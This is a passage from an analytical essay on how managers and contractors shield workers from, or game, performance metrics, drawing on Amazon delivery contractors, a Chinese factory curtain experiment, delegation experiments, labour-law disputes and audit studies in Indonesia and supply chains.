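Decoupling means keeping the formal metric in place while day-to-day work follows other rules. John Meyer and Brian Rowan described decoupling in "Institutionalized Organizations" (1977), arguing that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, then keep those structures separate from the actual work. A contractor might post a driver ranking every Monday because Amazon's staff like to see one, but assign routes by who knows the neighbourhood.

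*Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?* (Haack and Schoeneborn, 2014) discusses Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell's 2012 distinction between two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, the classic kind, people don't do what the policy says. In means–ends decoupling, they follow the policy, but it does little for its stated goal. Amazon's drivers who make an extra stop at intersections for the camera are an example of means–ends decoupling. Complying gives them no relief from the metric, so only policy–practice decoupling can shield workers.

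### Scores in newsrooms and courts

Angèle Christin studied five newsrooms and four criminal courts, according to Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017). The newsroom software shows how many people are reading each article, and the courts' tools estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Christin's *Algorithms in practice* (2017) describes similar "decoupling" in both places, meaning a gap between what the algorithms were supposed to do and what they did.

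She also found that journalists and legal professionals reduced the algorithms' influence through foot-dragging, gaming and open critique. For instance, a judge might drag his feet by leaving a risk score unread, and an editor might tell her managers that clicks are a poor measure of reporting.

Christin counts gaming as a form of buffering, but many of the people in her study were protecting their own judgement rather than anyone below them. A court officer who altered the answers behind a risk score could help or harm the defendant. Her fieldwork shows that professionals in very different jobs resist scores in similar ways, but it doesn't show that anyone else benefits.

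### Curtains around a production line

The best test of shielding comes from a factory in southern China that made mobile phones and wireless data cards. Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, calls the company Precision. Managers could see across the factory floor, and hat colours showed each person's rank. Bernstein first placed three Chinese-born students on the lines as ordinary workers for a month, and only three senior managers at the site knew who they were.

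Co-workers taught the students faster ways to do their tasks and told them to switch to the official method whenever a manager came near. The official way of attaching barcoded chip covers took two hands and several extra steps, and one student estimated that the workers' shortcut was at least four times faster. Line supporters, who were junior supervisors, acted as lookouts. Line leaders, one level up, pretended not to notice the shortcuts when their own superiors were present. One line leader said that the best leaders kept "one eye closed and one eye open". This was decoupling, because the official instructions stayed on the wall while workers used their own methods, and buffering, because supervisors kept the people who enforced those instructions at a distance.

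Workers earned a flat rate per shift, so the shortcuts didn't increase their pay. They said they needed the shortcuts to meet their targets, and that explaining a better method to management took too much time or got them into trouble.

Bernstein had planned to make the lines more visible in his second study. But while engineers were hanging a curtain between two lines to keep the experiment clean, a worker remarked that everyone would be more productive if curtains went all the way around. He tested her idea instead. Two randomly chosen production lines worked behind curtains for five months. Each line had a day shift and a night shift, which gave him four line-shifts to compare with 28 others that made nearly the same product.

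| Average defect-free units per hour | Before the curtains | After the curtains |
|---|---|---|
| Lines with curtains | 216.0 | 240.0 |
| Other lines | 219.1 | 218.2 |

The curtained lines gained 24 units an hour while the others lost about one, a difference of 25 units or 12%. Bernstein puts the improvement at up to 10–15%. When he allows for differences between individual lines, his estimates fall to 15 to 17 units, or 7% to 8%. The night shift's output also rose, even though its workers believed the curtains were there for something the day shift was doing, so the gain probably didn't come from workers trying harder because they felt observed.

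Behind the curtains, workers moved between stations to clear bottlenecks and learned one another's jobs. On one line, a supporter had workers copy down English error messages they couldn't read, got an engineer to translate them, and posted the translations by the computer. Workers also wasted less time performing for visitors.

These results come from only two physical lines in one factory, and Bernstein couldn't take the curtains down again to see whether output fell. Although the curtains hid the work, the company's computers still recorded every finished unit. So the experiment supports shielding workers from observation, but it doesn't show that they do better when nobody measures their output.

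### Warehouse managers who edit the hours

Few researchers have studied managers who stand between workers and an algorithm. *Constructing Algorithmic Authority* (2025), which examines the agencies that manage live-streamers in China, notes that most of the research concerns the direct relationship between platform and worker. One recent exception is a study of Amazon's warehouses, where workers deal with both a tracking system and a manager.

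*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) draws on two years of fieldwork that began in September 2020 and included observing workers' online forums and interviewing 16 people from 16 warehouses. The tracking system records the time between scans and flags a gap of more than a few minutes as "time off task". One worker said that more than two hours of time off task would lead to instant dismissal.

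The flag may be wrong, for instance because a conveyor stopped or the scanner logged the worker out. The manager asks what happened and can clear the record or issue a warning. One worker said she was lucky to be on good terms with management when the system recorded an hour of her work as a break. Someone whose manager disliked her might have received a warning for the same error.

Managers can use the same editing tools to protect themselves. They are accountable for throughput per hour, which is the volume their team handles divided by its total hours, and one worker said managers often hid hours to avoid a bad figure. If a team handles 10,000 items in 100 hours, its rate is 100 an hour. If the manager moves five of those hours to another category, the rate rises to about 105, although nobody has worked faster.

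Another worker, who had helped to run the picking section, said she tried to arrange people's days so that nobody spent a whole shift collecting items from the shelves. On days with very high volume, she had no time to think about this, so she forgot and had someone pick for ten hours.

None of the 16 interviewees was a manager, so they may have misread some managers' motives. But their accounts show that workers depend on managers' discretion even where a computer does most of the measuring.

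### What Amazon's delivery contractors can keep from drivers

Drivr's software lets the owner of a delivery contractor decide how drivers see their scores. The owner can remove any driver from the rankings, turn rankings off for the whole team, or exclude everyone who delivered fewer than a set number of packages. Drivr presents the package minimum as a way to stop drivers with easy routes from outranking the real top drivers, so it is as much about making the ranking fair as about relieving pressure.

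Owners can attach their own notes to each scorecard, with praise, coaching or links to training guides. A note that explains how to fix rejected delivery photos would be a simple case of translation. But Drivr doesn't advertise any way to change the scores, and its scorecards highlight every result below "fantastic". Amazon also keeps its own figures, so an owner who hides a poor ranking may spare a driver some embarrassment but doesn't change the contractor's score.

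Two owners in Portland, Oregon, Tracy Bloemer of Last Mile Delivery and Ryan Schmutzer of Triton Transportation, went much further. McFarland reports in *They took a stand against Amazon for their drivers* (2021) that Bloemer began telling her drivers in 2020 to ignore pressure from Amazon's station staff and load only as many packages as felt safe. She kept extra drivers on the payroll to deliver the rest. Amazon paid her by the route, so each extra driver reduced her profit.

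Schmutzer gave easier routes for a couple of weeks to a driver returning from a serious illness. His drivers said he stood up for them when station staff shouted at them to load faster. Many of the 15 former employees McFarland interviewed called Schmutzer the best boss they had ever had. Even so, one said he used to wake up dreading how many packages he would have to deliver.

Bloemer says that when she complained about growing loads, Amazon told her that her extra drivers were the cause, because its algorithm treated routes finished on time as evidence that one driver could carry more. She understood that the algorithm would reset after 30 days, so she stopped sending help for 45 days. Her drivers were close to quitting, the loads didn't shrink, and she went back to helping them. Amazon said its routing system doesn't work that way. This outcome fits Amazon's denial at least as well as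 Bloemer's explanation, since parcel volumes were also rising during the pandemic.

In June 2021 the two owners gave Amazon two days to accept a list of demands. According to VICE's *Amazon Delivery Companies Revolt Against Amazon, Shut Down*, they wanted limits of 250 packages, 150 stops and 8.5 hours per route, $20 an hour for drivers, at least 40 routes for each company, and $36 million. Amazon refused, and both companies stopped delivering. Amazon said the owners had put their drivers' livelihoods at risk and it was helping the drivers find work with other contractors. The owners sued that October for $15 million, according to Rogoway's *Delivery contractors sue Amazon over 'unsafe' working conditions for their drivers* (2021).

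The owners were also acting in their own interest. Their letter asked for compensation for both the companies and the drivers, and Amazon had been giving their companies fewer routes. But a limit on stops would still have made the drivers' days easier.

### What an intermediary needs in order to shield workers

Bloemer could protect her drivers for as long as she could pay for spare ones, but contractors with thin margins can't do that for long. In their letter, the Portland owners alleged that Amazon planned in April 2021 to cut its reimbursement for drivers' wages to $16 an hour, when they were paying $18. For a company with 40 ten-hour routes, that gap would have cost $800 a day. Amazon raised the rate to $17.50 within weeks, which would have reduced the cost to $200 a day. VICE's *I Had Nothing to My Name* describes other contractors who started with little capital and struggled with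 rising van repair costs.

Managers also need some discretion, such as the power to clear an idle-time record or to decide what a driver sees. Real-time data on each worker can take that discretion away. For example, a dispatcher can't reinterpret a score for a driver who has already read it on her phone. More than two-thirds of the Amazon drivers and warehouse workers in the Shift Project's survey said their employer used technology to monitor the quality of their work. Li and Bernstein (2022), in *Effects of Transparent Performance Data on Employee Performance*, describe a growing trend of sending performance figures directly to employees.

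Amazon can also bypass the owner. It blocked one of Bloemer's drivers from its app after he hit the mirror of a parked RV, so she could no longer give him routes. She didn't think he deserved to lose his job, and he told McFarland the collision was his only infraction. Amazon said it excludes a small fraction of drivers for repeated or serious violations, but wouldn't explain this case.

Shielding workers is much easier when upper management trusts the people below it. Precision's managers allowed the curtains, so the workers behind them could experiment openly with one another and call an engineer when they had a serious problem. Before the curtains, line leaders had to protect the same shortcuts by pretending not to see them.

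A contractor with several large customers could refuse one customer's terms and survive, but the Portland companies had no customer but Amazon, and neither did the Palmdale contractor that recognised its drivers' union. Amazon also limits the size of its contractors, so it loses little when one of them stops work. An owner may well decide that protecting the drivers is too risky for the business.

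### A test for telling shielding from gaming

A manager or contractor who claims to be protecting workers may be protecting their own score. To tell the difference, it helps to ask whether the record is true, whether the work still serves the real goal, and who bears the risk if something goes wrong.

Bloemer's use of spare drivers passes easily. By her own account, Amazon knew about them, the parcels still reached customers, and she paid for them herself. A warehouse manager who clears an idle-time flag caused by a broken conveyor also passes, because the correction makes the record more accurate. A manager who hides hours to raise the team's throughput fails the first question. If the company then expects the same rate next month, the workers bear the risk as well.

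Precision's production lines are a harder case. Each line had a whiteboard showing its hourly output, and managers complained whenever the figure differed from the target. One line supporter therefore wrote 240 each hour, whatever the line had made. The line still produced enough by the end of the shift, and the company's computer system had the true count, so nobody seems to have been worse off. This looks like shielding, but the false record would become dangerous if managers ever relied on the whiteboard to find faults.

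Supervisors on the same lines also hid extra workers. The rules allowed one worker per station, but one student counted 17 people at 13 stations. When an important visitor came, supervisors sent the extra workers to a rest area. The arrangement helped both the customer, who got real phones, and the workers, who had an easier job that day. But it made the hourly target look achievable with 13 people. Precision often agreed to prices based on large efficiency gains that no one had yet shown were possible. If managers set the next target on the same false basis, a later crew might have to meet it without the extra four people. On balance this is gaming, even if the supervisors meant it kindly.

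The hidden workers also illustrate the main objection to shielding, that it conceals bad targets from the people who could change them. The suggestion boxes on Precision's lines stayed empty, and senior managers were surprised to learn how many ideas the workers had kept to themselves. Brayne and Christin found that predictive algorithms in policing and the courts moved discretion into less visible and less accountable parts of the organisation. Shielding can also hide abuse. The Portland owners wanted to stop Amazon from seeing their payroll, which Amazon said it checked to make sure drivers received fair and lawful pay.

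However, speaking up also has drawbacks. The Portland owners say that before they stopped work, they raised their concerns with Amazon but got no lasting solution, and the leaders of Wells Fargo's retail division treated complaints about sales goals as excuses. A manager who has already tried speaking up may reasonably prefer to protect the workers quietly.

The objection is strongest when the intermediary covers up the shortfall. A dispatcher who asks for 160 stops but reports 182 destroys the evidence that 182 was too many, which a report of 160 would have preserved. By contrast, Precision's curtains left the output figures intact, and after about a month the company's analysts noticed that the two lines were doing better. Many people then went behind the curtains to find out why.

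## How lead firms benefit from gaming they did not order

If a contractor's shortcut improves a lead firm's figures and somebody else suffers the consequences, the firm has less reason than Precision's staff to ask why the figures improved. It gets the faster deliveries or the lower injury rate, and if the shortcut becomes public, it can point to its rules against it. This gives the firm plausible deniability, which means it gains from misconduct but can credibly, and sometimes truthfully, say it neither ordered nor knew of it.

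### From a tight schedule to a dismissed contractor

Imagine a lead firm that requires drivers to check their brakes every morning. Its vans could still go out unchecked, without anyone ordering it, through five steps:

1. The lead firm sets targets that are hard to meet together. Its routes fill a ten-hour day, and the brake check takes another 15 minutes that it doesn't pay for.
2. It bans the shortcut in writing. The contract says no van may leave without a check.
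3. It does little checking of its own. Drivers tick a box on a form, and nobody compares the forms with the times the vans left.
4. It rewards the result. Contractors whose vans finish on time earn a bonus.
5. It dismisses a contractor once somebody exposes the practice, then gives the routes to another on the same terms.

Together, these steps leave the contractor to choose which rule to break, and because of the ban, the contractor is at fault whichever it chooses. Each step still has an ordinary explanation, and a lead firm would deserve criticism if it left out the ban or kept a contractor that had broken it.

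Suppose the firm has 100 contractors who all skip the check, and each contractor's extra punctuality is worth $2,000 a week to the firm. Somebody exposes one contractor every two weeks, and replacing that contractor costs $50,000. The resulting crashes cost $3,000 a week per contractor. Auditors could end the practice for $50,000 a week.

| Invented example: lead firm's weekly result | Others pay for the crashes | Lead firm pays for the crashes |
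|---|---|---|
| Little checking | +$175,000 | −$125,000 |
| Audits that end the practice | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |

Under the same written ban, auditing loses the firm money if others pay for the crashes, but saves it $75,000 a week if it pays for them itself.

The lead firm may pay for crashes in the end if contractors who expect to bear the cost charge more for each route. This is less likely if the injured drivers bear much of the cost, if new owners underestimate it, or if a contractor closes before the claims arrive.

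A recent dismissal in New York shows how hard the last step is to interpret. In November 2026 Amazon ended its contract with Kaizen Management Solutions, whose roughly 200 workers made same-day deliveries. According to Streetsblog NYC's *Council Speaker Slams Amazon For Delivery Worker Layoffs* (2026), Amazon said an investigation had found that Kaizen put several cargo bikes back on the road before necessary repairs. Amazon also alleged fraud, including failing to record drivers' hours accurately. An anonymous Kaizen worker rejected this and said that by that standard Amazon would have to shut down every contractor.

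Ending the contract may have been responsible if Amazon's account is right, but dropping one contractor would leave the cause in place if the conduct was common, as the worker claims. No public evidence supports either claim. The workers lost their jobs, including any whose hours Kaizen had under-recorded.

### What the lead firm knew

The lead firm in the example gains $175,000 a week whether or not anyone there knows why the vans are punctual, so the gain doesn't prove that the firm knew about the gaming.

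Intent means someone at the lead firm wants contractors to skip the check. A manager who doesn't want this but knows contractors are doing it still can't honestly claim ignorance.

The US Supreme Court set out two requirements for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. The defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A manufacturer had bought a competitor's deep fryer in Hong Kong, without US patent markings, and copied it. It then asked a lawyer whether its product infringed any patents, without telling him it was a copy. The court held that this was enough to treat the company as if it had known it was infringing a patent.

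Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, so a negligent firm may have had no suspicion at all. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

If a firm can remove a 5% chance of a $1 million crash by spending $20,000 a year to compare brake forms with departure times, it should do so, because the expected loss is $50,000. A firm can still be honestly ignorant if it took reasonable care and the contractor deceived it anyway.

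| Lead firm's state of mind | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Intent | A planner's message that counts on drivers skipping the check |
| Wilful blindness | A manager who hears a credible warning and then cancels an audit |
| Negligence | Departure times that would have exposed the practice, which nobody compared |
| Honest ignorance | Regular audits that contractors defeated with convincing forgeries |

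Earlier cases are hard to sort this way. Network Rail's directors trusted a falling accident rate that nobody had audited, so their ignorance could be both honest and negligent. At Wells Fargo, Carrie Tolstedt's order to stop discussing the sales goals with the chief risk officer is evidence that she withheld information from a colleague, not that she lacked it herself.

Knowledge of the gaming may also reach middle managers but not executives. A station manager, for example, might know that drivers skip the check, while the executives who set the route times are unaware of it. If the station manager is responsible for punctuality, he has a reason to keep this from them and, like other intermediaries, to deny that he knew.

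A firm's response to a warning usually reveals more than its account of the past. A firm that had been unaware might look for the same practice at other contractors and lengthen the route times. If a firm only replaces the contractor, a claim of ignorance will be much harder to believe next time.

### Experiments on delegating a selfish choice

Economists have used laboratory games to test whether people act more selfishly through an intermediary and whether they escape blame for it. In "Self-Interest through Delegation" (2010), John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber ran three experiments in which some participants repeatedly decided how much money to share with a recipient, while others hired agents to decide for them.

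Recipients got significantly less when agents made the decision than when principals did, and in many cases got close to nothing. A principal can get a selfish split without asking for one. Suppose one agent gives the recipient $3 out of $10 and another gives nothing. If principals move to the second agent, the first has to become less generous or lose the work. A lead firm that gives more routes to the contractors with the best figures can have the same effect, even if it doesn't know how they achieve them.

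In "Shifting the Blame" (2012), Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher studied who gets the blame. Participants played in groups of four. Player A could choose an equal split of five points each, or an unequal one that gave A and B nine points each and the two receivers one point each. A could also leave the choice to B. One of the receivers could then give up a point to take away up to seven points from the others.

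When A chose the unequal split directly, receivers mainly punished A. When A delegated and B chose it, they mainly punished B, although A could have guaranteed everyone an equal share. The unequal split earns A nine points, four more than the equal split, so losing five to punishment would leave A worse off. But if A delegates and the receiver punishes only B, A keeps all nine. Bartling and Fischbacher found that avoiding blame was a powerful motive for delegating.

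They also proposed measuring responsibility by how much a person's decision raises the probability of the unfair outcome. This measure predicted punishment better than measures based on the outcome or on intentions. Suppose that 10% of contractors in a delivery chain skip brake checks when the schedule is comfortable, and 70% do when it is tight. By setting the tight schedule, the lead firm raises the probability of a skipped check by 60 percentage points. A contractor who then skips the check raises it by another 30 points, from 70% to 100%. By this measure, the lead firm is twice as responsible as the contractor, even though only the contractor broke a rule.

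In Lucas Coffman's "Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)" (2011), an outsider could punish a player for keeping money from a poorer one. Outsiders punished the player less when the transaction went through an intermediary, even a completely passive one, although using the intermediary left the poorest player with less. A passive intermediary makes no choice that could excuse the first player, so Coffman attributed the leniency to the distance between that player and the harm.

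In "Intermediaries in Corruption" (2014), Mikhail Drugov, John Hamman and Danila Serra simulated petty bribery between private citizens and public officials. Bribery increased when the two sides could deal through an intermediary. The researchers concluded that the intermediary reduced both sides' moral reluctance, and suggested that anti-corruption policy should examine whether using intermediaries for government services is legitimate.

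### How far the games apply to firms

These experiments show that delegation can make selfish behaviour easier and reduce blame for it, but not how large either effect is in a company. The participants played for small sums, without the contracts, lawyers or long business relationships involved when a lead firm uses contractors. A company's decisions also pass through many people, including some whose job is to prevent misconduct.

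Hamman's agents are probably the most like delivery contractors, because they competed for work from the people they served. Bartling and Fischbacher's game is less similar to contracting. Player B got the same nine points as A from the unequal split, while a contractor may get a small bonus and risk its whole business. The receivers also knew who had made the choice, whereas a pedestrian injured in a crash may not know whether Amazon's route or the contractor's instruction made the driver hurry.

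Lead firms are sometimes blamed publicly for what happens at their contractors. When Kaizen's workers lost their jobs, Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, criticised Amazon, not Kaizen. Her reaction isn't typical, because she was already negotiating a bill to regulate Amazon, but a firm with a famous brand on its vans may attract blame that a person delegating a task in a laboratory experiment would avoid. Public blame doesn't necessarily lead to legal liability. Researchers have since run related experiments in which people delegate dishonest tasks to AI.

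### Weil's fissured workplace

In *The Fissured Workplace* (2014), the economist David Weil explained how companies separate control from liability. In his account, large companies concentrate on what earns them the most, such as their brand and product design, and hand much of the other work to outside firms. A hotel cleaner might wear the hotel brand's uniform and follow its manual while a staffing agency pays her. Weil calls such a workplace fissured because the employment relationship is split among several companies.

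In Weil's account, the lead firm keeps control by setting detailed standards for the work, monitoring the results and penalising contractors that fall short. The contractor becomes the legal employer and takes on the wages, insurance and most of the liability for injuries. It also has to compete for work at a price over which it has little influence, so it often looks for savings in labour and safety. That price may be too low for the contractor to meet the lead firm's strictly enforced standards honestly, which gives it a reason to game them.

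Workers' health insurance costs can depend heavily on who employs them. Sellers (2026), in *Why the Amazon-New York delivery fight is really an HR story*, cites Bloomberg's finding that workers at one of Amazon's New York contractors paid $266 a month for individual cover, or 43% of its cost, compared with a national average of 16%. Amazon offers its own warehouse employees plans for as little as $20 a month. Weil told Bloomberg that the costs of benefits, liability insurance and workers' compensation would probably rise if Amazon employed its drivers directly.

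Amazon's control fits Weil's description well. Bloomberg found that Amazon governed which drivers contractors could hire, when they worked and how they smelled, according to Popular Information's *Amazon's $5 deception*. But when a contractor closes, its workers may struggle to collect what it owes them. New York State requires larger private employers to give 90 days' notice of a mass layoff or pay severance. In August 2026 the Teamsters filed a complaint alleging that most drivers at closed contractors never got the notice, and that Amazon may owe up to $11 million in back wages. The claim against Amazon depends on treating it as responsible for the contractors' workers.

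### Ordinary reasons for standards and small contractors

A company might write detailed standards and use small contractors even if it gained no legal protection. Customers expect the same service from every van with Amazon's name on it. US trademark law also gives a company that licenses its brand a reason to control quality, because it can lose the trademark if it doesn't. And a lead firm can compare contractors fairly only if it measures them all the same way.

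Small contractors have advantages. An owner who lives nearby may know which roads flood, and has a financial interest in looking after the vans. The lead firm can add contractors as demand grows, and one contractor's failure interrupts only part of its service. Wuthmann (2026) reports in *NYC Council bill pits Amazon against Teamsters union* that opponents of New York's bill, including the National Urban League and business groups, argue that it would devastate a network of small businesses. Amazon has more than 40 delivery contractors in the city.

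This reply convincingly explains why contracting exists, and it means nobody should infer bad intent from the structure alone. But it doesn't settle who should pay when the structure causes harm. A company can choose contractors for their local knowledge and still profit from a shortcut it would have stopped if it had to pay for the crashes.

Amazon doesn't fit all five steps equally well either. Checking was weak when it relied on the Mentor app, which drivers could switch off. It has since put cameras in the vans and made safety more than two-fifths of the scorecard. A firm that only wanted to avoid knowing about dangerous driving would be unlikely to do that. The suspicion that Amazon wants to avoid knowing is stronger for things a camera doesn't measure, such as whether the route left enough time for a break.

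### The Palmdale complaint

The US case that came closest to a ruling on Amazon's responsibility for its contractors' workers concerned union bargaining. In the *Order Consolidating Cases, Consolidated Complaint, and Notice of Hearing*, dated 30 September 2024, a regional director of the National Labor Relations Board alleged that Amazon controlled the labour relations policy of Battle Tested Strategies, its Palmdale contractor, and was therefore obliged to bargain with the Teamsters but had illegally refused.

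According to the complaint, someone acting for Amazon told workers in the station's parking lot that the contract was over and that they should not support the union. Amazon then allegedly began cutting the contractor's routes on 20 May 2023 and removed the last on 23 June, the day before the contract ended. The complaint does not allege that anyone falsified a metric.

One allegation is still relevant to gaming. In April 2023 the union asked Amazon for its performance requirements for the drivers, records of its part in disciplining them, and details of the technology that tracked them. The regional director alleged that Amazon was required to provide this information but refused. It could help show whether a contractor's demands came from Amazon or from the contractor.

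Amazon denied that it had to bargain. According to FreightWaves, it argued that one joint employer doesn't have to recognise a union just because the other does. It also called the contractor's recognition of the union unlawful because the union had not shown uncoerced majority support. The contractor recognised the union only after learning that it would lose its contract. That timing is some reason to look closely at the decision, but it doesn't show that the drivers opposed the union.

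### A settlement without a ruling

Amazon tried to stop the case in court, but on 29 December 2025 the federal appeals court for the western states upheld a decision that judges could not issue an injunction in a labour dispute. Hearings before an administrative law judge had begun that September and continued into 2026.

In April 2026 the labour board's general counsel, its chief prosecutor, settled with Amazon despite the union's objection. Judge Rebekah Ramirez approved the settlement in May. FreightWaves reports that she held that the union's arguments about joint employment did not require her to reject it. Johnathon Ervin, the contractor's former owner, had written to the board to oppose the settlement. FreightWaves estimates that the settlement's two weeks' pay would cost Amazon about $250,000 if all 84 eligible workers claimed it and earned $1,500 a week.

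House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats questioned the settlement in a letter on 1 September. The general counsel's guidance permits clauses in which a company admits nothing, mainly when the regional office has not yet done substantial trial preparation, but the Palmdale hearing was already under way. The Democrats also objected to a second settlement offer to Amazon, made in June, that again protected the company from liability as a joint employer.

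The Teamsters asked the board on 28 May for permission to appeal. The general counsel's office and Amazon opposed the request in early June. The NLRB's docket, *Amazon.com Services, LLC and its agent Amazon Logistics, Inc*, lists the case as open and shows no ruling on the request through 15 July 2026. The union's prospects may have worsened since then, because the Senate has confirmed a third Republican member, and Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift* predicts that the board will reconsider several union-friendly precedents.

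No judge has therefore decided whether Amazon was a joint employer in Palmdale. The settlement doesn't prevent the question from coming up again, and the Teamsters say dozens of similar cases remain. But federal rules may become less favourable to the union. According to Sellers, the US Department of Labor was working in 2026 on a rule that would narrow when two companies count as joint employers for wage and hour purposes.

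### New York's bill had not passed

The New York City Council had not passed the Delivery Protection Act by 1 December 2026. The bill was still in committee, where members had set it aside for further study after a hearing on 9 April, according to La Nación's *Zohran Mamdani, alcalde de Nueva York*. It had 35 sponsors on the 51-member council, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani had promised to sign it.

As introduced in February 2026, the bill would make operators of delivery warehouses employ their core warehouse and delivery workers directly. Operators would also need a city licence, which the city could refuse or revoke for a pattern of breaking workplace safety, traffic or environmental laws. Workers would get six hours of training a year and, except in cases of misconduct, 30 days' notice of dismissal with reasons.

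The direct-employment rule may not survive. The World Socialist Web Site's *DSA and union leaders push bill to recognize Amazon delivery drivers* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Menin was open to removing the ban on subcontracting and had considered a version that would only license and regulate the warehouses. Her statement in Streetsblog NYC's *Wednesday's Headlines* (2026) called for a "licensing framework" that would protect workers and keep their jobs in the city, but did not mention direct employment. Mamdani wanted the council to pass the bill unchanged.

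Amazon says the bill could add up to $5 to an order and that it would have to consider moving its operations out of the city. A lawyer for a business coalition that Amazon backs has threatened to sue. Amazon has not explained the $5 figure, according to the World Socialist Web Site, a partisan outlet hostile to the company and critical of the bill's supporters. The strength of the opposition suggests that contracting is worth a good deal to Amazon, but it doesn't show how much of that value comes from efficiency and how much from lower benefits, weaker unions or limited liability.

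### The British claim by drivers and on-site managers

In Britain, a law firm is bringing a group claim for Amazon drivers and for on-site managers, who also often work on a self-employed basis. The firm describes the case in an article on the legal news site Mondaq that also advertises for claimants. The firm says more than 900 people have enquired about joining. It says hundreds of claims are in conciliation, the stage before a tribunal, and some have reached the Employment Tribunal. It reports no decision.

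The claimants want holiday pay, the minimum wage and rest breaks, among other rights. British law gives these rights to employees and to a broader category called workers, but not to people who are genuinely self-employed. The firm argues that Amazon monitors the claimants closely, directs their work and gives them no real right to send a substitute. If the tribunal rejects the case against Amazon, the firm will argue that the delivery contractors owe the money instead.

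This claim is unusual because it includes on-site managers. These managers may pass targets down to drivers, yet the firm says Amazon controls both groups in the same way. If that is accurate, a manager who presses a driver to hurry may have little more freedom than the driver. A ruling in the managers' favour could give them paid holidays and rest breaks, but it wouldn't decide who was responsible for a false entry that a manager had ordered.

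### What a change of employer would do about gaming

All three disputes concern employment status. Resolving them would not directly settle who is responsible for a false scan, a hidden defect or an unreported injury. The effect on gaming would depend mainly on which costs and duties moved to the lead firm.

A finding of joint employment under US labour law would require Amazon to bargain over the working conditions it controls and give the union relevant information. Drivers could then negotiate over the pace of work or the way managers use camera alerts. The finding wouldn't automatically make Amazon responsible for the contractor's records. Federal injury rules, for example, require whichever employer supervises the workers day to day to keep the injury log, even if another company pays them.

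Employing drivers directly would change more. An employer generally has to pay for harm its employees negligently cause at work, while a company that hires an independent contractor often does not, unless it controls the work closely. Amazon would therefore bear more of the cost of crashes, and audits that lose money today might pay for themselves. Amazon also couldn't end its connection to a problem by ending a contract.

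But direct employment doesn't remove the reasons to game a metric. Wells Fargo and the veterans' hospitals employed their own managers, and the allegations about unrecorded injuries in Amazon's warehouses concern workers whom Amazon mostly employs directly. The World Socialist Web Site objects that even the original version of New York's bill would leave Amazon in control of the pace of work and the surveillance of drivers.

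The licence might do more to reduce gaming than its supporters' focus on employment suggests, because it would penalise violations themselves. A warehouse operator that risked losing its licence over repeated safety violations would have a reason to find out how its contractors met their targets. If the council drops direct employment, it will matter whether a contractor's violations count against the warehouse operator. If they don't, the operator could keep its licence by replacing the contractor.

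## What reduces gaming by intermediaries

A warehouse operator has little reason to fear losing its licence over safety violations if nobody finds them. More checking could help, but auditors are also intermediaries, with clients to please and records to fill in. Two field experiments, in Indonesia and India, tested how much checking helps and under what conditions.

### Government auditors and village oversight in Indonesia

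A national programme in Indonesia gave villages money for small projects, typically about $8,800 to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. In each village an elected team bought the materials, hired the workers and accounted for the spending. As the intermediary between the government and the workers, the team could bill for rock that never arrived, or for neighbours who had worked unpaid.

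In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) compared two ways of checking these teams in 608 villages. Normally a project had about a 4% chance of a government audit. In randomly selected areas, villages learned before construction began that auditors would definitely come and read out their findings at a public meeting.

Olken also randomly chose villages for closer oversight by residents. These villages received 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings where the team explained its spending, because Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend uninvited. In some of them, the invitations came with an anonymous comment form, and a researcher read out a summary of the answers.

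To estimate what each road really cost, engineers dug ten holes in it and measured the layers. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken also built four short test roads to learn how much material normally disappears during construction. He counted any spending the village reported above the estimate as missing.

| Measure | Missing spending without it | Missing spending with it |
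|---|---|---|
| Certain government audit | 27.7% | 19.2% |
| Invitations to residents | 25.2% | 23.0% |
| Invitations and comment forms | 25.2% | 22.8% |

Making an audit certain reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, or roughly 30%. The estimate is less certain for the roads alone, where it falls to 4.8 points in one version of the analysis, than when Olken includes culverts and retaining walls. Villages audited during construction did no better than those still waiting for an audit, so the threat seems to have mattered more than any corrections the auditors made.

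Some of the misconduct may have moved to hiring, which the auditors didn't check. Relatives of village officials were eight percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road in audited villages than in other villages, and relatives of the project's head were 14 points more likely. About 30% of all households had somebody working on the road. The teams may have replaced stolen money with jobs for their families, or they may have expected relatives to work harder. Olken leans towards the first explanation but calls the evidence suggestive.

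Almost a fifth of the spending was missing even when an audit was certain. Auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly missing receipts or skipped procedures, which rarely prove theft. The audits had the most effect where the village head faced an election within two years, so village heads may have feared voters more than prosecutors.

Oversight by residents made little difference overall. The invitations raised attendance by about 15 people, or 40%, and reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points, but the fall in total missing spending was too small to distinguish from chance. Materials made up most of the bill, and missing gravel costs each resident only a little, whereas a worker has a good reason to ask about his own pay.

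The comment forms worked only when they bypassed the village government. When schoolchildren took them home, missing spending fell by five to nine percentage points, although not every version of that estimate is statistically significant. When neighbourhood heads handed them out, missing spending did not fall, and the answers were more favourable. The heads probably gave the forms to people who liked the project. A lead firm that asked its contractors to hand out a survey to their drivers would run the same risk.

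### Which auditors record violations in factories

Many multinational companies hire private auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 such audits at almost 6,000 suppliers, all by one large auditing firm. Auditors recorded fewer violations when:

- somebody on the team had audited the factory before
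- the team had less experience or less training
- the team was all male
- the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer.

Auditors who return to the same factory may concentrate on the problems they found last time, or become too friendly with its managers. But auditing experience seems to help. Managers of auditors told Short and colleagues that experienced staff learn to detect child labour even when no children are present during the visit. A buyer could therefore send experienced auditors but rotate them between factories.

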